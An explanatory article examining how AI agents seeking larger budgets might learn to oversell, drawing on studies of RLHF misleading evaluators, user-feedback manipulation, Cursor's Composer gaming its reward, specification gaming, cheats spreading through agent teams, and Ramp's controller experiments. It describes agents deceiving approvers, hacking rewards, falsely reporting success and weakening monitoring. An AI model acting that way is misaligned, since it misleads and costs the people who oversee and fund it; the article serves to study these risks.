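# AI agents learning to write persuasive justifications for more resources

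## What does it mean for an AI agent to argue for more resources?

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task over many steps, using tools to run code, search the web, edit files or spend money. Each step uses resources, so the people who run agents usually set limits on computing, money, time or the number of tool calls. A resource request is an agent's appeal to have a limit raised, and its justification is the part that explains why. The approver, who grants or denies the request, may be a person or another piece of software.

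A justification can win approval without accurately informing the approver. An agent that benefits when its requests are approved, for instance because its training rewards finished tasks, may learn to write whatever gets approved.

### Tokens, budgets and caps

Companies that sell access to language models mostly charge by the token, a small unit of text. OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens* puts one token at roughly four characters, or three-quarters of an English word. Users pay for the text that goes into the model and the text that comes out. The output they pay for includes the reasoning that some models produce before they answer, which isn't shown in the answer.

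In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran eight models on 500 real software problems and found that an agent used about a thousand times as many tokens as an ordinary chat about code. Most were input tokens, because the agent carries the whole record of its work into each new step. If it opens a file near the start, the user pays for that file again at every later step.

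Costs on that scale can grow unchecked when nobody is watching. *Agent Contracts* (Ye and Tan, 2026) recounts a case from late 2025 in which two agents kept asking each other for clarification for eleven days, at a cost of $47,000. *Token Budgets* (Khan, 2026) catalogues 63 confirmed overruns from 2023 to 2026. Khan went looking for overruns, so the catalogue doesn't measure how common they are, but it does show that they recur across largely unrelated projects.

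The usual remedy is a budget with a hard cap. OpenAI's *Build a per-run spending controller with the Responses API* (2026) gives an invented example in which an agent has two cents to answer a support ticket. Its first reply costs one cent. A second could cost as much as 1.46 cents, more than remains, so the controlling software stops the run before the agent can send that reply. Much budget software enforces limits this way, without any argument, and some of it also tells the user what to change. When a run crosses a limit in Docker's agent software, a standard message, rather than a plea from the agent, names the exact setting to raise.

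Arguments for more resources arise when someone can raise a cap on request, and this arrangement became common in offices in 2026. IBTimes UK's *Meta Employees Burned $221M in AI Tokens in One Month* (2026) reports that the research firm SemiAnalysis spoke to more than 50 corporate customers and found that most now set AI budgets. Apple lowered the daily cap for some engineers from $300 to $200 in October 2026, and employees who need more will be able to seek an exemption from senior leadership, according to Gurman's *Apple lowers internal AI usage budgets in move to reduce spending*. Digiday's *The case for and against AI token capping* describes a similar process at the advertising agency Brainlabs, where staff who use up their allowance show their work to their department head, who moves them up a tier if the work is good.

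In all of these cases, an employee makes the request. The same is true of the request forms that AI companies now build into their products. According to OpenAI's *Manage usage limits and overages in ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu*, an administrator of ChatGPT's corporate version sees how much the employee has used, reads a written justification, and approves or denies the increase, either for the month or permanently. Software can also review such requests, and Anthropic's *Giving admins more visibility and control over Claude spend* invites customers to automate their reviews. A process for justifying more AI spending in writing therefore already exists, and the difference with agents is that they write the justification instead of the employee.

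### One request from start to finish

Paperclip, a platform for running AI agents at work, documents a full version of this change. It has an ordinary cap as well. Paperclip's *Set a monthly budget and enforce it* describes a warning at 80% of the budget and a hard stop at 100%, after which a person either raises the budget or leaves the agent paused. But a monthly cap is a blunt tool for a single purchase, so Paperclip's *Require board approval before an agent spends money* adds a step in which the agent itself has to ask. ("The board" is Paperclip's name for the people in charge.)

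The guide's sample request is for a $20-a-month hosting plan. The agent is preparing a test version of a website for a customer, and the free plan runs out of capacity at the third update of the day. Its instructions forbid it to start any subscription without approval, so it stops and files a request with a title, a paragraph on why the money is needed, the exact action it recommends, the cost, the risks and the alternatives it considered. One alternative is to stay on the free plan and trigger the updates by hand, which the sample describes as viable but slow. The agent then marks the task as blocked and exits.

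A person opens the request and can approve it, reject it or ask for a revision. If they approve it, Paperclip restarts the agent, which buys the plan and resumes the task. If they reject it, the agent drops the purchase, notes the reason and doesn't try again without new instructions.

Other designs use different mechanisms to keep the decision from the agent. In *Concordat* (2026), a framework for programming agents, the model can ask for a human decision but only the approver can make it. When the budget can't support a request, *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) sends it to the agent's owner, whose approval increases the budget and adds an entry to the log. Neither rule restricts what the agent writes in its request.

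Paperclip's guide says that "the board approves the action, not the explanation." This is right about authority, since approving the hosting plan authorizes nothing else, but it seems doubtful as a description of how people decide. The board member hasn't watched the third update fail, so unless they go and look, most of what they know about the need for the plan is what the agent wrote.

### What the approver cannot see

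The decision depends on two quantities that the approver doesn't observe. One is the agent's real chance of finishing the task with the extra budget. The other is the value of further work, meaning how much better off the approver will be for having approved it. Economists study such problems as contracts under asymmetric information, in which one side knows or does things that the other can't observe. Ye and Tan base their framework for agent budgets partly on that theory.

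The approver learns little about how many tokens an agent will need by judging how hard the task looks. Bai and colleagues found that the number of tokens agents used was only weakly related to experts' estimates of how long each problem would take a human programmer. Of the problems the experts estimated at under 15 minutes, 6.7% took more tokens than the average problem estimated at over an hour.

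More spending doesn't reliably mean more progress. When Bai and colleagues ran the same agent four times on the same problem, success rose a little from the cheapest run to the next cheapest and then levelled off. The expensive runs contained much more repeated viewing and editing of the same files, which looks a lot like repeated work without progress. An extension could still be worthwhile, since a run may have cost more because it hit trouble that a cheaper run happened to miss. But an agent's claim that "I have done a great deal of work and need a little more" is weak evidence that a repair is nearly done.

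An agent's costs may be easier to predict than its success. Bai and colleagues found that one run could use as many as thirty times the tokens of another on the same task, though the most expensive run typically cost about twice as much as the cheapest. A later study, *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026), found a spread of only 1.34 times between runs with identical instructions, and found that the distribution of costs took few resources to predict. An approver with good records might therefore forecast the bill fairly well and still have little idea whether the agent will produce a working repair.

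In principle, the agent is better placed than the approver to judge whether it needs more resources, because it has the failed tests, the error messages and the list of fixes it has already tried. It may still draw the wrong conclusions from them. The approver could usually find all of this in a log, but reading the log takes time, and saving the approver's time was a large part of the reason for using an agent, so the approver reads the justification instead.

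### A repair worth ten dollars

Suppose an agent has used up its budget before finishing a repair to a program. A finished repair is worth $10 to the approver, and an unfinished one is worth nothing. Extending the budget costs $5 whether or not the repair succeeds. The money already spent can't be recovered, so it is irrelevant to the decision.

If the chance of success is p, approval brings an expected return of $10 × p for an outlay of $5, a net gain of

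10p − 5 dollars.

That is positive only when p is greater than one half. *Coding agents ignore their own budgets*, from the finance-software company Ramp, reports an experiment with the same threshold for extending coding agents' budgets. A correct approval scored one point, a mistaken approval scored nothing, and a denial scored half a point whatever would have happened.

Now suppose the agent's evidence supports a 30% chance that the repair will work. Spending $5 would return $3 on average, so the approver should refuse. But the agent writes that the chance is 70%. The approver believes this, expects a return of $7, and agrees. The approver expects to gain $2 but loses $2 on average. Over ten such requests, the approver would pay $50 and could expect about three working repairs, worth $30 in total.

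The approver will have trouble noticing this from any single case. The repair works three times in ten, and the claim of 70% then looks sound. A failure proves little, because a repair with a true 70% chance of success also fails three times in ten.

In this example, exaggeration loses money only when it raises the stated chance of success from below 50% to above it. If the evidence supports 60% and the agent writes 90%, the approver accepts a request that was worth accepting anyway. If the evidence supports 30% and the agent writes 45%, the approver still refuses. Understating the chance also costs money. If the true chance is 70% and the agent reports 30%, the approver refuses and forgoes an expected gain of $2, so refusing every request isn't a safe policy either.

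### Honest argument, persuasion, deception and error

Persuasion, in the broad sense, is any writing that makes the approver more likely to grant a request. It isn't wrong in itself. An agent with a good case should make it well, because an approver who gets a muddled account of a sound request is likely to refuse it.

Honest argument is persuasion that leaves the approver with a fair picture of the evidence. The repair agent could argue honestly even with a 30% chance of success. It might say the odds are poor but the fault is holding up a release, so a finished repair is worth $20 rather than $10. If that is true, spending $5 returns $6 on average, and the approver should agree. The agent has then changed the decision by giving the approver true information about the value of the work.

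An agent uses deception when it gets its request for more resources approved by creating a false belief. In the simplest case, it estimates its chance of success at 30% and writes 70%. True statements can also deceive. "All but one of the tests now pass" may be accurate and still mislead if the remaining test is the one that checks for the fault and the others passed before the agent began.

An agent can also make an honest error, in one of two ways. In the first, the evidence is bad. For example, the tests have a flaw, so everything the agent can see supports a 70% chance of success even though the repair is hopeless. An agent that reports 70% here has represented its evidence correctly. In the second, the evidence supports 30%, but the agent misreads it and sincerely reports 70%. Such misjudgement is plausible, since the models that Bai and colleagues tested consistently underestimated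 their own token costs.

An agent oversells when it makes a stronger case than its own evidence supports, whether or not it intends to mislead. This definition covers both the agent that misreads its evidence and the agent that lies about it, but not the agent with the faulty tests. Defining overselling by evidence is practical because anyone with the log can compare a claim of 70% with the record of failed fixes, while it is hard to establish what a language model intends, or even whether "intends" is the right word. The approver also loses the same $2 whether the agent misread its evidence or lied. The difference between misreading and lying still matters when choosing a remedy, because better forecasting would help an agent that misreads its evidence but not one that reads it correctly and writes something else.

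### Reward hacking and RLHF

Reward hacking is one way an agent might come to oversell. An agent hacks the reward when it scores well on the measure used to train or test it without doing what the measure was meant to capture. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) treats this as closely related to specification gaming, the broader habit of meeting the letter of an objective but missing its purpose, and reserves "reward hacking" for exploits aimed at the measurement itself. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) gives the example of an agent that is supposed to look something up but calls the search tool, ignores the result and guesses the answer. If approvals were the measure, getting $5 by claiming that a repair had a 70% chance of working when it had a 30% chance would also be reward hacking.

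The second is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Nobody can write a formula for a good answer, so developers collect people's judgements of which outputs are better and train a second model to predict those judgements. *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (Lambert, Gilbert and Zick, 2023) describes how this model of human preferences serves as the reward. Training then pushes the language model towards outputs that score highly. The score reflects whatever the raters could judge. If they saw only the repair agent's request, they could judge how convincing it was but not whether the repair later worked.

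## Why would seeking approval teach an agent to persuade instead of inform?

At least five processes, including RLHF, could push an agent towards overselling, and only one of them requires the agent to intend anything.

The most direct way for an agent to learn persuasion is through training that rewards approval itself. A developer who wants an agent to write better requests for resources might collect approvers' decisions and reinforce the requests they granted. Training then makes the agent more likely to write whatever those requests had in common, whether that was solid evidence or a confident tone.

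A developer can create the same pressure without scoring requests. Suppose training rewards only finished repairs, and an agent has a 30% chance of finishing one if it gets another $5. If approvers grant 20% of candid requests and 70% of confident ones, candid agents will finish 6% of these repairs and confident agents 21%. The developer does want finished repairs, but the agent doesn't pay the $5, so this reward favours confident requests by the same ratio as a reward for approvals would. The ranking reverses if the developer values each repair at $10 and subtracts the money spent from the reward. Each approval then loses $2 on average, so confident requests lose an average of $1.40 each and candid ones 40 cents.

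Selection can also happen outside training. Agent developers try several prompts and keep the ones that seem to work, some agents keep notes between tasks, and companies collect templates. If a template stays in use because requests written with it were approved, overselling can spread even if the model doesn't change.

An agent could also learn to persuade through imitation alone. Language models learn from human writing, which includes grant applications, budget memos and investor pitches, mostly written by people who wanted money. An agent that has to justify a bigger budget may promise that success is close simply because people usually do so in such documents.

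Finally, an agent might exaggerate as part of a plan. It works out that a larger budget would help it reach its goal and that its request would be refused if it reported the honest figure of 30%, so it writes 70%. Only this case requires intent. An approver who reads "the repair is nearly done" can't tell which process produced the sentence.

### A copying example

In a hypothetical example, half of all requests are candid, and the other half are confident and oversell. Approvers grant 20% of the candid requests and 70% of the confident ones. In the next round, agents copy each style in proportion to the approvals it won.

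Out of 100 requests, the 50 candid ones get 10 approvals and the 50 confident ones get 35. The confident share of the next round is therefore 35/45, or about 78%. Each further round multiplies the ratio of confident to candid requests by 70/20, or 3.5, so the share rises to about 92% and then 98%. Each agent in the example writes the way the successful requests were written, without lying on purpose or changing its mind.

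Even if only one request in a hundred is confident at first, confident requests still make up about 60% after four rounds.

Now suppose that approvers catch a fraction c of the overselling, and that a caught request earns nothing, so nobody copies it. Confident requests then succeed at a rate of 70% × (1 − c). Candid requests spread only when that rate is below 20%, which means c must exceed 5/7, or about 71%.

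| Overselling caught | Confident share at start | After round 1 | After round 2 | After round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 78% | 92% | 98% |
| Half | 50% | 64% | 75% | 84% |
| 80% | 50% | 41% | 33% | 26% |

Catching half of it only slows the spread of confident requests. Approvers can also grant more candid requests. If they granted 35% of these instead of 20%, catching half would be enough to stop confident requests from spreading.

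### When the argument fails

The argument holds only if approvals affect what agents write later. If nobody rewards an approval, directly or through the tasks it helps to finish, and nobody copies the successful requests, the agent won't learn to persuade even gullible approvers. This may be true of many agents today, since an agent trained under a fixed resource cap has nobody to ask for more.

Seeking approval also won't teach an agent to persuade if confident requests aren't approved more often. An approver who reads the log and finds four failed fixes will refuse the repair, however confident the request sounds. And training can't reinforce overselling if the agent never does it, perhaps because earlier training made it reliably honest.

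If agents write confidently only when their evidence is good, approvers are right to prefer confident requests. But an agent can copy the confident tone without having good evidence, and as more agents do this, the approvers' preference becomes a mistake.

### Copying the pitch that won

The closest experiment to the copying example is in *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025), where a small language model wrote two sales pitches for each of 1,024 electronics products. Twenty simulated customers, played by another model, chose between the two pitches. El and Zou then trained the first model on the pitch the majority preferred and discarded the other. They did the same with campaign messages and social media posts, using two models of about eight billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model).

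By their count, harmful content such as misrepresentation or disinformation rose in nine of ten comparisons, although the models were instructed to stay truthful. The increases were modest. In the sales task, one model's rate of misrepresentation rose from 0.91% of pitches to 1.43%, and the other's from 2.28% to 2.41%. Misrepresentation also didn't closely track winning. The model with the larger increase won hardly more often than before, while the other won about 56% of contests against its original version.

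In one check, real people compared the original pitches with those from a variant of the second model that had also learned to predict the customers' comments. They preferred the variant's pitches in 520 of 925 comparisons. So copying winners can make text more appealing to humans and somewhat less accurate. But this advantage of 56 to 44 is far weaker than the 70 to 20 in the invented example, and a single pass of training didn't make honest sellers dishonest.

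### Wen et al. and the three rewards

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) is the main historical demonstration that rewarding approval can teach a model to mislead real people. It distinguishes three rewards. The oracle reward is what the developer wants, which in the paper is a correct answer. The human reward is the judgment of a person with limited time. The training reward is RLHF's automatic substitute for that judgment. For a resource request, the oracle reward would be whether the extra money is worth spending, the human reward would be whether the approver says yes, and the training reward would be a program's guess at whether the approver would say yes.

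Training rewards the agent only for winning approval from an evaluator that stands in for the reader. If that evaluator has the same weaknesses as a hurried reader, an agent that learns to exploit them may exploit the reader too.

Wen and colleagues tested this on two tasks with known answers. In QuALITY, a reading test with passages of about 5,000 tokens, the model had to choose between two answers and argue for its choice. In APPS, a set of programming problems, it had to write a program, which counted as correct if it passed all of the problem's tests (34 on average).

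For QuALITY, the researchers tried two training rewards: a model that imitated people's judgements of arguments on this task, and a general model of human preferences built from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two chatbots' answers. For APPS, the reward was for passing the two simplest tests, because a pilot study had found that human evaluators mostly checked programs with a few simple tests of their own.

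Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes to evaluate each answer, and ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to evaluate each program, which they could run. Both groups judged output from before and after RLHF without knowing which was which.

| Task and training reward | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong outputs judged correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| QuALITY, task-specific | 6.0 points | 42.9% to 58.5% | 41.0% to 65.1% |
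| QuALITY, general | 9.4 points | 40.8% to 48.2% | 46.7% to 70.2% |
| APPS | 14.3 points | 31.3% to 45.7% | 29.6% to 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three. False positives, meaning wrong outputs that evaluators judged correct, rose by 24.1 points on QuALITY with the task-specific reward and by 18.3 points on APPS.

The evaluators put in at least as much effort after RLHF as before. They used their full three minutes on QuALITY both times, and on APPS they spent slightly longer on the programs written after RLHF and wrote slightly more tests. But the outputs had become harder to judge. On QuALITY, the model fabricated evidence both before and after RLHF, but its earlier fabrications were sometimes nonsense, while the later ones sounded authoritative. It also stopped contradicting itself halfway through an argument. On APPS, it wrote tangled programs that the evaluators couldn't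 follow, so they relied on their own tests. In one case, the tangled program passed all the evaluator's tests but only 26.8% of the real ones. The earlier model's program failed the evaluator's first test, though it passed 58.3% of the real ones.

As a control, Wen and colleagues trained the same models on the oracle reward, which rewarded only correct answers. Correctness went up, and false positives rose much less than they had under the imperfect rewards. This supports their explanation, because optimization alone didn't produce the misleading outputs. On QuALITY, however, the arguments became unconvincing because the training didn't reward good explanations, and evaluators often answered that they weren't sure. An agent rewarded only for being right about its needs might likewise explain a sound request poorly.

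The models had about seven billion parameters, which was small even then. Evaluators spent three to ten minutes on each review and gave a verdict on correctness rather than detailed comments. The short reviews seem a fair match for resource requests, because few people will spend more than ten minutes on a request for $5.

### Was the experiment fair?

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later raised a more serious problem in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*. They examined the code and argued that the setup had pushed the models into misleading people.

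On QuALITY, the model that scored the arguments wasn't given the passage, so it could reward an argument for sounding right but couldn't check it. The model in training was given only the opening of each passage. Chandna and colleagues estimate that 86 to 88% of these openings didn't contain enough information to answer the question, so the model could rarely have worked out the right answer. When they reran the original code, the model learned to choose the same letter about 98% of the time and argue for it.

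They then gave both models the full passage, switched to a newer model and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training as the reward increased. When they withheld the missing text again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed near chance, though it no longer fell as the reward rose. They fixed only one of the three setups and didn't rerun the human evaluations. The programming task had a milder version of the fault, with about a third of the problem descriptions cut short. Chandna and colleagues would be somewhat surprised if such faults explained most of the programming result.

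Wen and colleagues replied in a forum version of the critique that they had intended the supervision to be flawed. They argued that a person with three minutes can't check a long article either, and that they had never rewarded the model for deceiving the evaluators or prompted it to do so.

The critique is persuasive about ordinary RLHF. A competent developer would show the scoring model the passage, and the size of the effect on QuALITY is probably a poor guide to what would happen then. But an approver who reads an agent's justification and not the log is in much the same position as the scoring model in the faulty setup, because both judge an argument without seeing the evidence. The corrected experiment suggests that showing the evidence to whoever gives the verdict would help. Even then, honesty may not be rewarded as much as it was on QuALITY, where a model with the full text could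 usually find a true answer that would win approval. An agent whose repair has a 30% chance of working often has no truthful justification that would get its request approved.

### Training on what users like

One of the critics, Micah Carroll, had already helped lead an experiment that found plenty of deception with a different kind of feedback. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained an eight-billion-parameter model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. These users rated conversations that they were part of and had a stake in, whereas paid raters usually judge an answer from outside.

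In one of the four settings, the user asks for a booking and the booking tool returns an error that the user can't see. Simulated users tended to give a thumbs-down when the model mentioned the error. During training, the model learned to say that the booking had gone through, act as if it had never tried, or talk the user out of the trip. An approver is in a similar position to the user, because they also depend on the agent's account of something they didn't see.

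An agent can learn to manipulate users even when only a few are easy to fool. In a setting modelled on therapy, Williams and colleagues made only 2% of users respond well to harmful encouragement, and gave the model background information that hinted at who those users were. The model learned to give them harmful encouragement and behaved properly with the rest. If the same happened with requests for resources, an agent could learn which approvers say yes to a confident plea, and an audit that averaged over all approvers might miss it.

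They also let the models write out reasoning that the users couldn't see. Some of it looked like strategic manipulation, but mostly the models rationalized whatever the training had rewarded, which the paper calls motivated reasoning. That fits the view that an agent can oversell without planning to. Mixing in ordinary safety training did little to fix this. Using another model to filter bad conversations out of the training data helped more, but sometimes left subtler manipulation behind.

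These users were simulated, and the researchers had chosen settings where they expected trouble. Cursor, a company that makes a code editor, has reported related behaviour with real users. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how Cursor trains its coding agent, Composer, on customers' reactions and releases a new version as often as every five hours. Cursor at first discarded any example in which the agent called a tool incorrectly. The agent learned to make a broken call on tasks it was likely to fail, because the example was then discarded instead of receiving a bad score.

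Composer also learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, since it couldn't lose points for code it hadn't written. This may be the closest thing in a commercial product to a strategic resource request, because the agent asked questions to protect its score rather than to learn what it needed to know. Cursor saw in its monitoring that the agent was editing less and less, and changed the reward.

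Jackson and colleagues argue that real users are harder to cheat than a benchmark because they are trying to get something done and will complain. This is reasonable for code edits, where the user soon finds out whether the program works, but less reassuring for budgets. An approver who refuses a request never learns what the money would have bought, and one who approves it sees only one outcome, which may depend heavily on luck.

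### Training to persuade

A developer could also reward persuasion openly. In *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*, Cheng and You (2025) trained a three-billion-parameter model to argue for claims on controversial topics. They rewarded it for how far it moved another model's opinion towards the claim, whether or not the claim was true. The model became much more persuasive, comparable to far larger ones, and its gains carried over to other kinds of listener model.

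Their setup is based on an economic theory called Bayesian persuasion. To see how it applies to requests, suppose 30 of every 100 unfinished repairs would certainly work with another $5 and the other 70 would certainly fail. A finished repair is again worth $10, so the approver will pay if the chance of success is at least one half. An agent that reveals which repairs would work gets 30 approvals, and the approver gains $150.

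Now suppose the agent recommends approval for all 30 good repairs and for 30 of the 70 hopeless ones. Half of the 60 repairs it recommends will work, so an approver who knows exactly what the agent is doing is still just willing to pay every time. Approvals have doubled, and the approver spends $300 to get $300 worth of repairs. The approver estimated the odds correctly, but the agent withheld the information that separated the good repairs from the bad ones. The theory assumes that the agent fixes its policy in advance and sticks to it, which a real agent might not do.

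Selecting for persuasion doesn't always make a model more persuasive, though. In *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026) tested several versions of a model on 835 people. Training it on examples of persuasive arguments moved readers' political attitudes 0.30 standard deviations more than the previous version did. A further stage trained it on pairs of arguments to favour whichever had moved earlier readers more. This is much closer to rewarding approval, but it had no detectable further effect (0.03 standard deviations). The pairs came from an existing collection, so the model never got reactions to its own writing, whereas in the copying example it would. Even so, the result is a reason not to assume that any training on people's responses will make a model highly persuasive.

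### Reward hacking in 2026

Most of these experiments used small models. The larger models that people now use for real work also hack their rewards, according to *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a survey from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has long warned about AI risk. For example, Cursor had another model audit 731 runs by Claude Opus 4.8 Max on a set of programming problems. The auditing model classified 63% of the successful runs as cases where the agent had looked up a known solution instead of working one out.

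Two of the findings that Rogero collects bear directly on approval. OpenAI and the research group Apollo Research found that when people's instructions conflicted with what the grader would score highly, a model called o3 tended to do what would score highly, and this tendency grew stronger as training went on. The research organization Transluce examined records of real coding sessions and found that agents often misreported their success to the user. Transluce also calls this overselling, but it means claims about work already done rather than requests for more resources. Nearly 2% of the sessions contained flagrant or highly consequential false claims of success or attempts to weaken monitoring.

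It's unclear whether better models do this more. Rogero cites studies that point in both directions, with exceptions for particular model families. But it seems clear that stronger models find more elaborate ways to do it.

*Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) includes office tasks, which are closer to budget requests than coding tests are. In one, the model has to record confirmed sales on the last day of the quarter, and the valid sales fall short of its quota. It can reach the quota by logging a sale that doesn't count, such as a colleague's. In another, a customer service agent is supposed to send every customer a link for rating its performance, and can game the ratings by sending the link less often to angry customers. Every model tested gamed the task at least some of the time in most of the eight settings.

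They also compared four pairs of models before and after reinforcement learning on reasoning problems, mainly in mathematics and code. The rate of gaming rose by 32% to 170%. The increase averaged about 300% in the coding settings and 43% in the others. The smaller figure is more relevant here because it suggests that agents can pick up a general tendency to satisfy the measure from training that never involved sales, ratings or requests. Telling models not to exploit the task, or giving them a way to drop out, reduced gaming but didn't end it. The models were mostly from 2025, and the tasks were artificial.

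### Agents that copy a teammate's cheat

In the copying example, a winning style spreads over several rounds. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms*, found that a single look can be enough for a style to spread. The study included 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents, most of which ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna.

Each agent got a programming problem in which one test was wrong, so that every correct program failed it. The instructions forbade writing code to fit the test and told agents to report a problem they couldn't solve. 7% of agents working alone cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared file of teammates' earlier submissions, each marked as accepted or rejected. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

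Agents cheated even without a cheating teammate. When Vaid added one sentence explaining that code passing the visible tests counts as accepted, 30 of 68 agents working alone cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents that had an empty file and no such sentence. The added sentence only told the agents what approval depended on and didn't recommend cheating.

Rejecting a cheat didn't stop other agents from copying it. Adding a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance cut copying from 96% to 68%. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, and 59 of the 172 agents that then saw the cheat still cheated. This matters because the 71% threshold depends on the assumption that overselling has no influence once an approver has caught it. If other agents can still read refused requests, they may learn to oversell from them, in which case catching 71% won't be enough.

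Vaid suggests two explanations. The "accepted" label may work as permission, and the teammate's code also supplies a method. An agent could get both from an archive of approved budget requests, by learning what approvers tolerate and how to word it. The analogy is imperfect because an honest request sometimes succeeds, whereas no honest program could pass the faulty test.

Agents don't always copy an accepted cheat. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw one, although Vaid mentions another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI model did. The habit also didn't always last. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on a new problem 70% of the time within the same conversation, compared with 32% for agents that had started with an empty file. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rate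 was 39%. The models' weights never changed in these experiments, and Vaid leaves open whether an accepted cheat does lasting damage if it gets into a shared memory or a training set.

Cheating has spread among agents even when no one planted a cheater. tbreak, a technology site, describes a September 2026 preprint on a team of AI agents writing mathematical proofs. After the team had genuinely solved 37 problems, one agent found a flaw in the automatic grader. The trick spread through the team's shared library, and agents used it to pass the remaining 34 problems in 27 minutes. About 24% of the agents objected, but they had no tools to stop it. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* discusses a real incident in which cheating also seems to have spread among OpenAI's agents. It is uncertain how much those agents influenced each other, because the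 ones that found the message board may already have been looking for ways to cheat.

### The missing experiment

None of these studies trained agents on resource requests. The closest training work involves budgets but no one to persuade. In *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* (2026), agents learned to finish more tasks within a stated budget, and they also improved on budgets they hadn't seen in training. In *BAGEN* (2026), models estimate the budget a task needs as a range, or answer that the task is impossible. A direct test would add an approver who can't see the log, reward some agents for approvals and others for accurate estimates, and compare what the two groups write when they are unlikely to succeed.

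## Do today's agents ask for more, and do they know what they need?

When Ramp gave coding agents a tool for requesting a bigger budget, they never used it. Other experiments suggest that agents also misjudge how much they need and are usually too optimistic. An approver can lose money on such an agent's request even if the agent has never learned to exaggerate.

### The agents that didn't ask

Ramp tested OpenAI's GPT-5.4 on SWE-bench Verified, the collection of software problems that Bai and colleagues also used. The agent had 50,000 tokens for each task and needed approval to continue once they ran out. Ramp gave it little more than a command line, to see the model's own behaviour rather than the effects of elaborate software around it.

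Ramp first added a counter to the prompt that showed how many tokens the agent had used and how many remained, along with a warning that a run would stop and fail if it exceeded its budget. In over 14,000 messages from several families of models, no agent mentioned the budget. Success rates, spending and the number of turns barely changed. Ramp then graded the agents on efficiency, with a score that fell as they spent more, and still saw no change. Finally, it added the request tool, which the agents never called in over 5,000 turns.

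Ramp suggests that nothing in a model's training connects a decision to its price. That seems plausible, but the zero result mostly measures whether agents ask for more without being told to. Paperclip's agents ask because they are instructed to, and an agent that wouldn't ask on its own might still write a convincing request when it has to.

### Approving its own extension

Ramp next made the agent decide for itself, at the token limit, whether to extend the run or end it. The agent approved its own extension 97% of the time when the instructions made approval the default, and 79% of the time when they presented the two options neutrally. It gave coherent reasons in each case, but the reasons depended more on the wording of the instructions than on the state of the work.

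Ramp doesn't report how many of these extensions led to a finished repair, so neither figure shows how often the agent was wrong to continue. The 18-point gap between them is more informative, because it shows how much approval depended on the way the instructions framed the question.

Part of the explanation may be that models judge their own work leniently. A simpler explanation is that the agent had no reason to stop, because it had been told to finish the task, stopping meant certain failure, and it didn't pay for the tokens.

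### Handing the decision to another model

In its next experiment, Ramp gave the decision to a separate model, the controller. The coding agent paused at the limit while the controller decided whether to extend the run. The controller received the task, the tokens used, the files changed, and the tests and commands run, but not the coding agent's assessment of its own progress.

The scoring rule had the same threshold as the $10 repair, so a controller should approve only when the chance of success is above one half. Ramp built a set of 100 tasks that had hit the limit, half of which would succeed with more budget, so always approving, always refusing or flipping a coin would each be right about half the time.

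| Controller | Correct when approval was best | Correct when refusal was best | Share approved | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 62% | 50% | 56% | 56% |
| GPT-5.4 | 58% | 40% | 59% | 49% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 70% | 60% | 55% | 65% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 60% | 48% | 56% | 54% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 58% | 52% | 53% | 55% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 72% | 62% | 55% | 67% |

The first two columns of Ramp's table imply that every controller approved between 53% and 59% of cases, although the article says that four of the six approved almost every one. The controllers leaned slightly towards approval, but their main weakness was that they couldn't tell good cases from bad ones. Their scores of 49% to 56% on only 100 tasks are indistinguishable from guessing.

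If every task had been a repair worth $10, GPT-5.4 would have spent $295 on extensions and got $290 worth of repairs. Opus 4.7, the best of the six, would have gained $85 out of a possible $250.

It is hard to know how much of this is the controllers' fault. A list of changed files and test runs may not contain enough information to predict success, and Ramp doesn't say how well an experienced programmer would do with the same list. All six controllers made the right decision every time when Ramp gave them the probability of success for each task, so the arithmetic wasn't the problem. Telling them only that about half of such tasks succeed didn't help most of them much, which is unsurprising because approval and refusal are worth the same at even odds.

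### A word from a colleague

Ramp then added a short recommendation from "a colleague" to the controller's prompt. The colleague recommended the better option for every task in one condition and the worse option for every task in the other.

| Controller | Correct with good advice | Correct with bad advice |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 98% | 6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 84% | 20% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 100% | 20% |
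| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98% | 18% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 64% | 52% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 90% | 34% |

GPT-5.4 Mini followed the colleague 98 times out of 100 when the advice was good and 94 times when it was bad. Warning the controllers that the advice might be wrong helped only slightly. Opus 4.6 was the exception. On one task that would have succeeded, it approved because a patch already existed and needed only a final round of tests. Opus 4.7 had the same evidence but judged the odds to be even and refused because the colleague had said to.

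An agent's justification is also unverified advice, and the agent has a stake in the answer. Ramp didn't show the controllers any justifications, so the experiment doesn't measure how easily an agent could persuade them. But a controller that can't judge the work and follows almost any recommendation seems a poor defence against overselling.

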